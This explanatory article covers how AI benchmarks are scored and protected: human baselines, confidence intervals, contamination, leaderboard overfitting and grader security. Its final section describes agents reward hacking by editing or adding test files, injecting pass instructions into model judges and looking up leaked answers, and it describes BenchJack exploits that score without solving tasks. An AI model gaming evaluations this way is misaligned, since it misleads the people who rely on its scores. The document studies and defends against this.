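When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player's result and raised the cap on level scores from 1.00 to 1.15. It gave two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to match, so a baseline near the record partly measured luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. The changes raised scores by about half a point for both people and machines.

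The median covers only the players who finished the level. If their number is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, so third place sets the baseline when four people finish. When two or three finish, second place sets it, as under the old rule. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight. The change therefore made scoring more lenient on the easy levels but often left it unchanged on the hardest ones. A baseline based on two people is also unreliable, since one slower tester would have raised the score of every AI system.

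The testers were 458 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They are probably more typical than the AI researchers who might otherwise have tested the games, but the group included only people who could get to San Francisco and were willing to spend that long on tests.

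The pay scheme may also have lowered the human results. ARC-AGI-2 used a similar scheme, and the LessWrong post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that people who earn a bonus for each task they solve in a fixed time do best by skipping the hard ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports times that fit this explanation. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1, although the designers allowed for about 20 minutes of play. Some people who gave up would presumably have solved the game if they had kept going.

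People and models received the same instructions and the same list of legal moves, and nobody told either that this was an ARC test. Other conditions differed. The testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, while ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry written notes from move to move. But each tester tried about nine new games per session, and by the ninth knew a good deal about how such games work.

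### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game solved it, not that any one person solved them all. In the published data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of those attempts, and weighting every game equally gives 45%. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. The success rate on the hidden games is probably lower, because ARC Prize made the public games easier.

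The 100% figure was also certain from the start, because ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could solve. A few very hard games can still pass this filter. A game that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten testers.

ARC Prize reports that two people tried all the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. These are individual scores, unlike the 100% human figure for ARC-AGI-2. The newer puzzles are harder for people, although a reader who compares the 98% with the 100% could easily conclude the opposite.

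Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on ARC-AGI-2, who solved 62% of all the grids they attempted, including those from puzzles that ARC Prize later rejected. On the puzzles that ARC Prize kept, people succeeded in 66% of attempts, and the average success rate per puzzle was 75%. These figures include many easy training puzzles. For the 120 semi-private puzzles on which ARC Prize scores commercial models, the LessWrong post estimates from a published chart that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle. Nine or ten people tried each one, so the average tester solved 53% or fewer.

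"Human level" on the same puzzles could mean 53% or 100%, depending on the wording. When the post appeared, GPT-5.2 and a refined version of Gemini 3 Pro had scored above the average tester, while the leaderboard still listed humans at 100%. The 53% is approximate, since the author took the number of solvers from a chart and invites corrections, but it is a much better estimate than 100% of what one untrained person would score. To certify that a system matches untrained people, an administrator should have each tester attempt a whole test, or a random part of it, and publish the spread of their scores.

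### Setting the pass mark

ARC Prize used a pass mark of 85% for ARC-AGI-1 and kept it for ARC-AGI-2, although the new puzzles were harder for both people and machines. The mark is far above the average tester's score on ARC-AGI-2 and well below the scores of the two ARC-AGI-1 testers. It works as a demanding target for a contest, but a system that reaches 85% hasn't matched humans in any exact sense.

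ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible entry that scores 100% on the games, and carries the prize over to the next year if nobody wins it. A pass mark of 100% is easy to justify because it represents human efficiency throughout, but it leaves no room for error. No game can count for more than 100%, so an excellent result in one cannot make up for a weak result in another. A system that gets full marks in 99% of all such games would have only a 58% chance of doing so in all 55 games of the private set, and a single faulty game could prevent anyone from winning. The rules also need to cover rounding, because 99.96% appears as 100% on a leaderboard with one decimal place.

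Administrators should fix the pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose the winners, perhaps without meaning to. Faisal reports that the four teams that scored above 85% in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest shared a $150,000 bonus pool, and that the best of them scored 91.25%. No team would have reached a mark of 92%, and an administrator short of money could have made a reasonable case for that mark after seeing the scores. Fixing the mark in advance also stops critics from raising it once a system has passed.

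When a score depends on a human baseline, the baseline needs to be fixed along with the pass mark. In April, ARC Prize kept ARC-AGI-3's pass mark at 100% but moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median, which made 100% easier to reach. The change looks harmless because ARC Prize published its reasons and the human replays for the public games, and the best model at launch had scored 0.50%, so nobody was near the prize. It would have been much harder to defend in December, with contestants above 70%.

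### Sampling error

A system that scores 85% on 120 puzzles might have scored 80% or 90% on another 120 of the same kind. The size of this error follows from the number of tasks n and the system's true rate p, which is the share it would solve of all puzzles of that kind. The standard error, or typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With p = 0.85 and n = 120, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 120), or about 3.3 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here is 6.4 points either way.

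*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. With 120 puzzles, the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 93%, so the system's true rate could be above or below 85%. The score is also the best of several submissions, which makes it more likely to be too high.

A contest can ignore this uncertainty if the prize depends on the score on one particular set of puzzles, because that score is known exactly. A certificate that a system "solves 85% of such puzzles" needs to include the interval, because the claim extends to puzzles nobody has tried yet.

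The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they are not. If a reading test asks ten questions about each of twelve passages, a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of such groups. When every group has m questions and results within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

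√(1 + (m − 1) × r).

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the 3.3 points become 6.3. If a model always gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, the factor is 3.2 and the test gives only as much information as twelve independent questions. Factors this large occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for clustered standard errors more than three times as large as those usually reported.

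The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game form a group too, since a player who misunderstands the game will do badly on most of them. The sample size is therefore the 55 games, not the several hundred levels. For the winning contest score of 72.56%, the standard error could be as high as 6 points, depending on how much the system's results varied between games. For a perfect score, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong because a system with full marks in all 55 games could still fall short in about 5% of new ones, at the 95% confidence level.

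### Several attempts and several runs

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. *evalci* notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The rules need to state how many attempts a system gets and how those attempts count toward its score.

ARC Prize allows two attempts at each test grid in its puzzles because some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. The second attempt makes the pass mark easier to reach. If the attempts were independent, a system that is right 61% of the time on each would solve about 85% of the puzzles, since 1 − 0.39² is about 0.85. The gain is smaller in practice because systems often repeat their mistakes. People also had two attempts when the puzzles were selected, which keeps the comparison reasonably fair.

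Averaging several full runs makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller separates two sources of error, the choice of tasks and the randomness of the model's answers. With K runs on the same n tasks, the standard error is

√((V + W ÷ K) ÷ n),

where V is the variance in difficulty between tasks (more exactly, in the system's chance of solving them) and W is the average variance of its answers to a single task.

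A system that always solves 70% of the puzzles and solves each of the others half the time has a true rate of 85%. The variance in solve rate between puzzles, V, is 0.0525, and the average variance between runs on the same puzzle, W, is 0.075. On 120 puzzles, one run has a standard error of 3.3 points, and averaging four runs reduces it to 2.4. Getting below 2.1 would require more puzzles, because additional runs only repeat the same 120.

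Reporting the best run instead of the average inflates the score. For the same system, the best of four runs would be 2.6 points above the average on those puzzles, with no gain in ability. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% has a similar problem, since ARC Prize describes it as the best observed score. Astra ran at six levels of reasoning effort in that set-up and scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The top score came from "high", the third-highest level, and Astra scored 98.4% and 98.6% at the two levels above it.

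### Passing on the lower bound

An administrator who worries about false passes can require the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the score, to clear the mark. For 120 independent puzzles and a mark of 85%, this means at least 109 correct answers, or 90.8%. A system with a true rate of exactly 85% would get at least that many only 4% of the time. The table compares this rule with the simple one, which requires 102 correct answers.

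| True rate | Chance of passing with 102 correct | Chance of passing with 109 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 56% | 4% |
| 90% | 97% | 46% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 98% |

The simple rule passes one in ten systems that are five points too weak. The strict rule almost never passes such systems, but it fails more than half of those that are five points better than required. The ARC-AGI-2 winner's 91.25% would have narrowly met the strict rule, while Frieder's 87.22% would not have.

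A longer test would produce fewer false failures. With about 380 puzzles, a system with a true rate of 90% would pass the strict rule nine times out of ten. But ARC Prize would have to write about 260 more hidden puzzles and pay people to try each one. The administrator of a yearly contest may prefer the false failures to that work and expense.

Where the milestone triggers safety duties and the developer bears the burden of proof, the evaluator should use the upper bound instead. With the same 120 puzzles and 85% line, a developer would avoid the duties only if its system got 94 or fewer right. A developer whose system got 95 to 108 right would win no prize but would still have to meet the safety duties.

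## Keeping test questions unseen and limiting repeated attempts

The error margin around a score assumes that the system has never seen the tasks and was not selected for scoring well on them by luck. Contamination breaks the first assumption when questions or answers reach a system before the test, usually through its training data. Adaptive overfitting breaks the second, even if the developer never sees the questions. The developer submits to a hidden test many times and keeps whatever scored well, and the scores gradually reveal information about the test.

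### Public, semi-private and private tasks

Developers need some public tasks to learn the format and practise. A score on those tasks certifies little, so ARC Prize decides its contests on the private set and tests commercial models on the semi-private one. In ARC-AGI-2, each hidden set contains 120 puzzles. The semi-private set is harder to protect because ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to the companies' servers.

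Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, every company whose models it tests must accept a zero-data-retention agreement, which bars the company from keeping a copy of the questions. Outsiders can hardly check that a company has deleted something, so ARC Prize takes other precautions. It turns off web search because a search query could leak a puzzle. It reads the code of outside submissions to check that it doesn't record the tasks or send them to unknown services. It limits the number of models it tests, partly because every test exposes the puzzles again, and it releases a new benchmark about once a year. It can also remove the results of anyone who targets the hidden sets and ban them from future tests.

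ARC Prize tests a commercial model only if its maker earns more than $10 million a month from it and similar services. It reasons that a company with many paying customers has to build models that work well in general, not just on one benchmark. That is plausible, but these companies also use their ARC scores in advertising, so they have a reason to optimize for the benchmark as well.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

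A system that has memorised the public tasks will do well on them and badly on the hidden ones. ARC Prize therefore checks that an outside team's public and semi-private scores are close before accepting a score from that team. It allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The limits differ because the difference in difficulty between the public and semi-private tasks varies across the benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles are easier than its semi-private ones, so a system should score higher on them even without gaming. In ARC-AGI-2, the two sets are much closer in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize has elsewhere described the public games as easier than the hidden ones.

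It matters which description is right because the rule depends only on the size of the gap. If the semi-private games are normally ten points easier, a system that scores 14 points higher on the public games has gained about 24 points from familiarity with them, and it still passes the check.

The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite problem, because it is too strict for a violation to prove cheating. If each set has 120 puzzles and a system's true rate is 85% on both, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √2 × 3.3, or 4.6 points. Even without cheating, chance alone would put the scores more than 3 points apart about half the time. ARC Prize can still use the check as a reason to look more closely.

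ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where a leak would raise the lower score towards the higher one. But if the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 are the easier ones, a leak would widen the gap. The gap also closes without a leak when systems get very good, since a system that solves everything scores 100% on both sets.

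### Writing new questions for an old test

When a benchmark has no hidden set, researchers can write one afterwards. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school word problems that Bean and colleagues judged a generally valid test of mathematics, to find out how much of the models' success came from having seen the questions.

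The new test, GSM1k, was useful only if it was as difficult as GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues had people write 2,108 problems without help from any language model, matching the number of solution steps in GSM8K. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped every problem on which the answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality check reduced the set to 1,375. Because language models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The final set has 1,205 problems, which means the team discarded 43% of those written.

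Three checks suggested that the two tests were comparable. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

Many later models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. Chance can't explain a drop that large, since a score near 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of only 1.2 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests they had partly memorised the test.

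The strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems as on the original ones. Their makers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the questions beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even contaminated models could do some of the mathematics, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

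These results are dated, since school arithmetic no longer separates leading models, but the method and the team's plan for releasing the questions are still useful. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. They also held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked while they were testing commercial models.

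Templates are a cheaper source of new questions. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages someone writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. A program can change the numbers for every test, so a model can't pass by memorising "624". It can still pass by memorising the method, though, and Zhang and colleagues object that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Forecasting contests are a better source of new questions because nobody knows the answers until the events happen, though the administrators may have to wait months for a score.

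### A model that recognises the test

Hidden questions protect a test less if they closely resemble public ones. ARC Prize's report on the 2025 contest gives an example from its tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, but models receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet in its reasoning, Gemini called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those digits.

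ARC Prize concludes that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It believes this helps models solve the hidden puzzles, but it can't tell how much, or whether the developers included the material on purpose. The example is good evidence that the training data included the ARC format, but not that it included any hidden answers, because Google could have got the colours from the puzzles ARC Prize publishes for training.

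This leaves the administrator with a conflict between two safeguards. Making the hidden tasks very different from the public ones prevents developers from preparing for them. But comparing scores on the two sets reveals contamination only if the tasks are similar, because otherwise a gap may mean that one set is harder. ARC Prize's main response was to replace the puzzles with games.

### FrontierMath and its funder

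The secrecy of a test also depends on who pays for it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the news site Ars Technica reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

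On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. On the same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed this out and reported that many of the contributors had not known.

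Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied below the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder or revealing that OpenAI had access to most of the data until around the launch of o3. He called it a mistake not to have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems that it would receive without solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

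The contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public as well.

The set of 50 was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed the score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the new set. Glazer said OpenAI could run its own test because it already had the problems used in that test.

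Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters asked for a written agreement, though one contributor doubted that anybody could check whether OpenAI kept to it. The promise is also too narrow, because a company that has the problems can test every trial version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, all without training on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit from having a test their models haven't seen. That is true of their research, but such a test helps their advertising less.

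One commenter estimated from job advertisements and per-problem fees that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Few organisations other than AI companies would pay that much for a test, so Epoch had a practical reason to accept the money. But it could have disclosed the funding at once.

OpenAI still has privileged access to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had when Epoch tested GPT-5.4 in 2026. For Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems and the solutions to 237 of them. For Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems entirely. This protects better than withholding only the solutions, because a developer that has a problem can look for the solution itself. Epoch revised the benchmark in June, and its *FrontierMath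 Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it.

The split makes it possible to look for signs of contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier test that also gave no sign of a leak. In that test, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the hardest problems at least once, including five that OpenAI had not seen.

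This is reassuring, but the test could miss a fairly large effect. Only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 had solutions unknown to OpenAI, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The true advantage from having the solutions could be anything from −5 to 25 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, which is stronger evidence because a model can't reach that score on the whole tier without solving nearly all the held-out problems too.

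Hidden problems can also have solutions that are already public. GPT-5.4 solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Suppose a test has 120 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120), or 4.6 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, which is about 15 points here, so the contestant can expect a best score of about 65%. With one attempt at 120 new questions, the same contestant would have an expected score of 50%.

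A contestant who learns from earlier scores can do much better. If the administrator reports exact scores, the contestant can recover the whole answer key in about 120 entries by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls.

Rounding the scores makes this harder, but a contestant can still succeed knowing only whether each random list scored above or below 50%. The contestant reverses all the answers in the lists that scored below 50%, so a list with 46% becomes one with 54%. The 1,000 lists then average 53.6%. For each question, the contestant submits the answer that most of the lists give. This combined list scores about 99% because the individual lists' errors mostly cancel out.

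With k lists and n questions, the expected score of the combined list is approximately

Φ(√(2k ÷ (πn))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. While the gain is small, it grows with the square root of k. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the same rate for the error of ordinary leaderboards such as Kaggle's.

ARC's puzzles are much harder to attack in this way, because a random grid is almost never correct and contestants submit programs, not answers. But a team can still submit many versions of a program and keep the one that happens to score highest. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 85% and are tested on 120 puzzles, with independent errors, the best will score about 90%.

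Kaggle usually protects a test by dividing it in two. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and their scores on the other part decide the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit. ARC Prize uses its semi-private puzzles for the leaderboard during a contest and its private puzzles for the final scores. This protects the prize money well, but the public leaderboard can still mislead anyone who reads it before the contest ends.

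### Giving feedback without revealing the test

Another approach is to reveal less with each score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose Thresholdout, a method for creating a "reusable holdout", which is a hidden test that developers can consult many times.

1. A developer has a program that scores, say, 90% on the training questions.
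2. Thresholdout runs the program on the hidden questions and compares the two scores.
3. If they are close, the developer learns only that they agree.
4. If they are far apart, the developer receives the hidden score with some random noise added.

A developer whose program really works therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person in it. Here, the noise keeps the replies from depending much on any one question.

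The number of checks that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden questions, as long as the developer's programs don't overfit too often. The limit on how often they can overfit grows only with the square of the number of questions. Once they reach that limit, the administrator needs a new test.

The method also assumes that the training questions and the hidden ones come from the same source. That is often true of a Kaggle contest, but a language model trained on much of the web has no matching set of training questions. On ARC-AGI-1, Thresholdout would wrongly count the greater difficulty of the hidden puzzles as overfitting.

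Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, and it needs only the hidden test. The administrator chooses a step size, such as 2 points, and the Ladder then treats each entry the same way.

1. It scores the entry on the hidden questions.
2. If the score beats the contestant's published best by more than 2 points, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2.
3. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

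Suppose a contestant's published best is 60%. An entry that scores 61.3% gets the reply "60". A second entry scores 62.7% and gets "62", and a third scores 63.5% and also gets "62". The contestant can't tell whether the third entry was better or worse than the second.

This defeats the voting trick, because almost all the random lists get the same reply and the contestant doesn't know which ones to reverse. A published score can also rise only about 50 times between 0 and 100%. Blum and Hardt use this limit to count the possible sequences of replies. There are few enough that the hidden test is probably accurate for every program the replies could lead the contestant to submit.

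They prove that the error of the published best score is, up to a constant factor, at most

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

for k entries and n questions. They also show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about (log k ÷ n)^(1/2).

The Ladder's bound grows slowly with the number of entries because it depends on log k. With 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the voting trick adds about 10 points after 1,000 entries and 49 points after 100,000, while the Ladder's bound rises only from 9 points to 10 if the constant factor is 1. With 120 questions and 1,000 entries, however, the bound is 39 points. The Ladder would still make cheating harder on such a test, but a bound that large is not a useful guarantee.

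This protection has a drawback for honest contestants, because the Ladder hides any real improvement smaller than the step. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't require choosing a step size and publishes a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant. They tried it on entries from a real Kaggle contest, and the resulting ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. When they attacked both leaderboards, Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

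Contestants can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a contestant opens ten accounts, the test needs ten times as many questions to stay as accurate. Checking identities is usually cheaper than writing that many questions.

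### How much overfitting real contests show

These calculations describe the worst case, and researchers who looked for adaptive overfitting in practice found less than they feared. Recht and colleagues (2019) made new versions of two standard image recognition tests, including ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years. Models did worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. The newest models did not lose the most, as they should have if years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop. The new pictures were probably just a little harder. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final scores in many Kaggle contests and found little overfitting in most of them.

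One likely reason is that real contestants submit working programs rather than random guesses. Good image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them give their developers far fewer independent chances at a lucky score than a thousand lists of random answers would. Most of the tests in these studies also had far more than 120 questions.

The evidence suggests that repeated attempts are less of a concern when the test is large and the contestants are ordinary. It is less reassuring for a small benchmark with a large prize, where a few contestants who deliberately exploit the leaderboard would be enough to decide the winner, and averages across contests would not reveal the problem.

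### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard can also give some developers more attempts than others. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model 17 points ahead of another should win about 52% of their contests, and one 100 points ahead should win 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests. It found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of their models at once and publishing only the score of the version they chose. Meta had 27 versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and the academic laboratories had none.

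To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A company that could keep the better result would have gained 17 points in the first case and 38 in the second.

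LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from noise.

The two sides also disagree about how much a company can raise its score by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, and that Singh and colleagues chose that amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

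A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. If each model gets 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good models should be about 14 points too high. LMArena adds that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive, because the chosen model has to keep winning.

New votes don't remove the advantage of testing many versions if the versions really differ. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one voters like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may only be the one that best suits the people who vote on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues also note that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the company sells.

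"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether developers can tune a model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by human votes. It trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of Chatbot Arena data, and compared them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts on which another language model judges the answers. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. A model can therefore get much better at this kind of question without getting much better in general, and companies with more models on the site collect more of the data. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that ArenaHard is a different test and uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

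Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also says that its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, that any developer may use them, and that it tested nine such models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues count four, all for their experiments, though LMArena's number includes models that work with images.

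Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish the score of every version a company tests and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena agreed to a milder rule. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, the chosen model's score will be provisional until it has received 2,000 new votes after its release. The new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but the company still benefits from having more versions to choose from. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a company made, although some companies would probably test fewer models if their failures became public.

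ARC Prize tells developers not to treat its evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. It publishes an unreleased model's results within 30 days of the model's release. The policy sets no deadline for models that are never released, so a company could have a weak version tested, drop it and leave no public record of the attempt.

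## Securing the grader against shortcuts

Hidden questions don't protect a test from a system that can change its own score. A program taking the Winograd test could only answer A or B, so it had no way to reach the grader. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that can run code, edit files and often use the web over many steps. An agent asked to repair a program may be working on the same computer that holds the tests for the repair, in which case it could pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the program.

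Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for high scores and can therefore teach it to look for shortcuts.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, grades an agent's repair by running the project's own tests on it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, point out that the tests run in the same container (a closed-off environment on a computer) as the repair, and that the grader accepts whatever results come out. The grader restores the official test files first but leaves any other files the agent has added. An added nine-line file can make almost every test appear to pass.

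### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues studied reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. They also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to go through before releasing a benchmark. The table lists the main remedies.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter what the grader uses | Run the grader elsewhere, and copy the agent's work out before examining it |
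| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers, in a file or online | Keep the answers off every machine and website the agent can reach |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as a program | Treat the agent's output only as data, and reject anything in the wrong format |
| Instructions to a model judge | A language model marks the work, and the work contains text telling it to award a pass | Mark off the agent's text, strip instructions from it, and check the verdict against fixed rules |
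| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the right answer somewhere, so a reply listing many answers passes | Require short answers to match exactly, and try the grader on wrong answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some path through the grader gives credit without checking the work | Check the content of every answer, and count crashes as failures |
| Trust in the agent's output | The grader reads results from a place where the agent could have written them | Have the grader produce the results itself |
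| Excessive permissions | The agent has internet access or administrator rights that the task doesn't require | Grant only what each task needs |

Some of these flaws are oversights. NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, published 5,000 of its questions with the answers. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, a crash in the grader produced no score, and the software that summarised the results did not treat a missing score as a failure.

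Flaws that are harmless alone can also be serious in combination. Unneeded internet access does little damage if nothing useful is online, but if someone has published the answers, a model can pass by looking them up.

### Attacking and repairing ten benchmarks

Going through 30 questions by hand takes time, and designers have to do it again after every revision. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the tested system's output reaches the grader, then searches the code for the eight flaws. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program that scores as high as possible without solving any task, and improves it until the score stops rising.

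To keep the attack realistic, the exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and cannot change anything beforehand. It can use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed fewer than 90% of the tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit relied on an isolation failure, misplaced trust in the agent's output, or both.

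Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks and let BenchJack attack them again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones. One round cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds on these four, which brought the share below 10% on each and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

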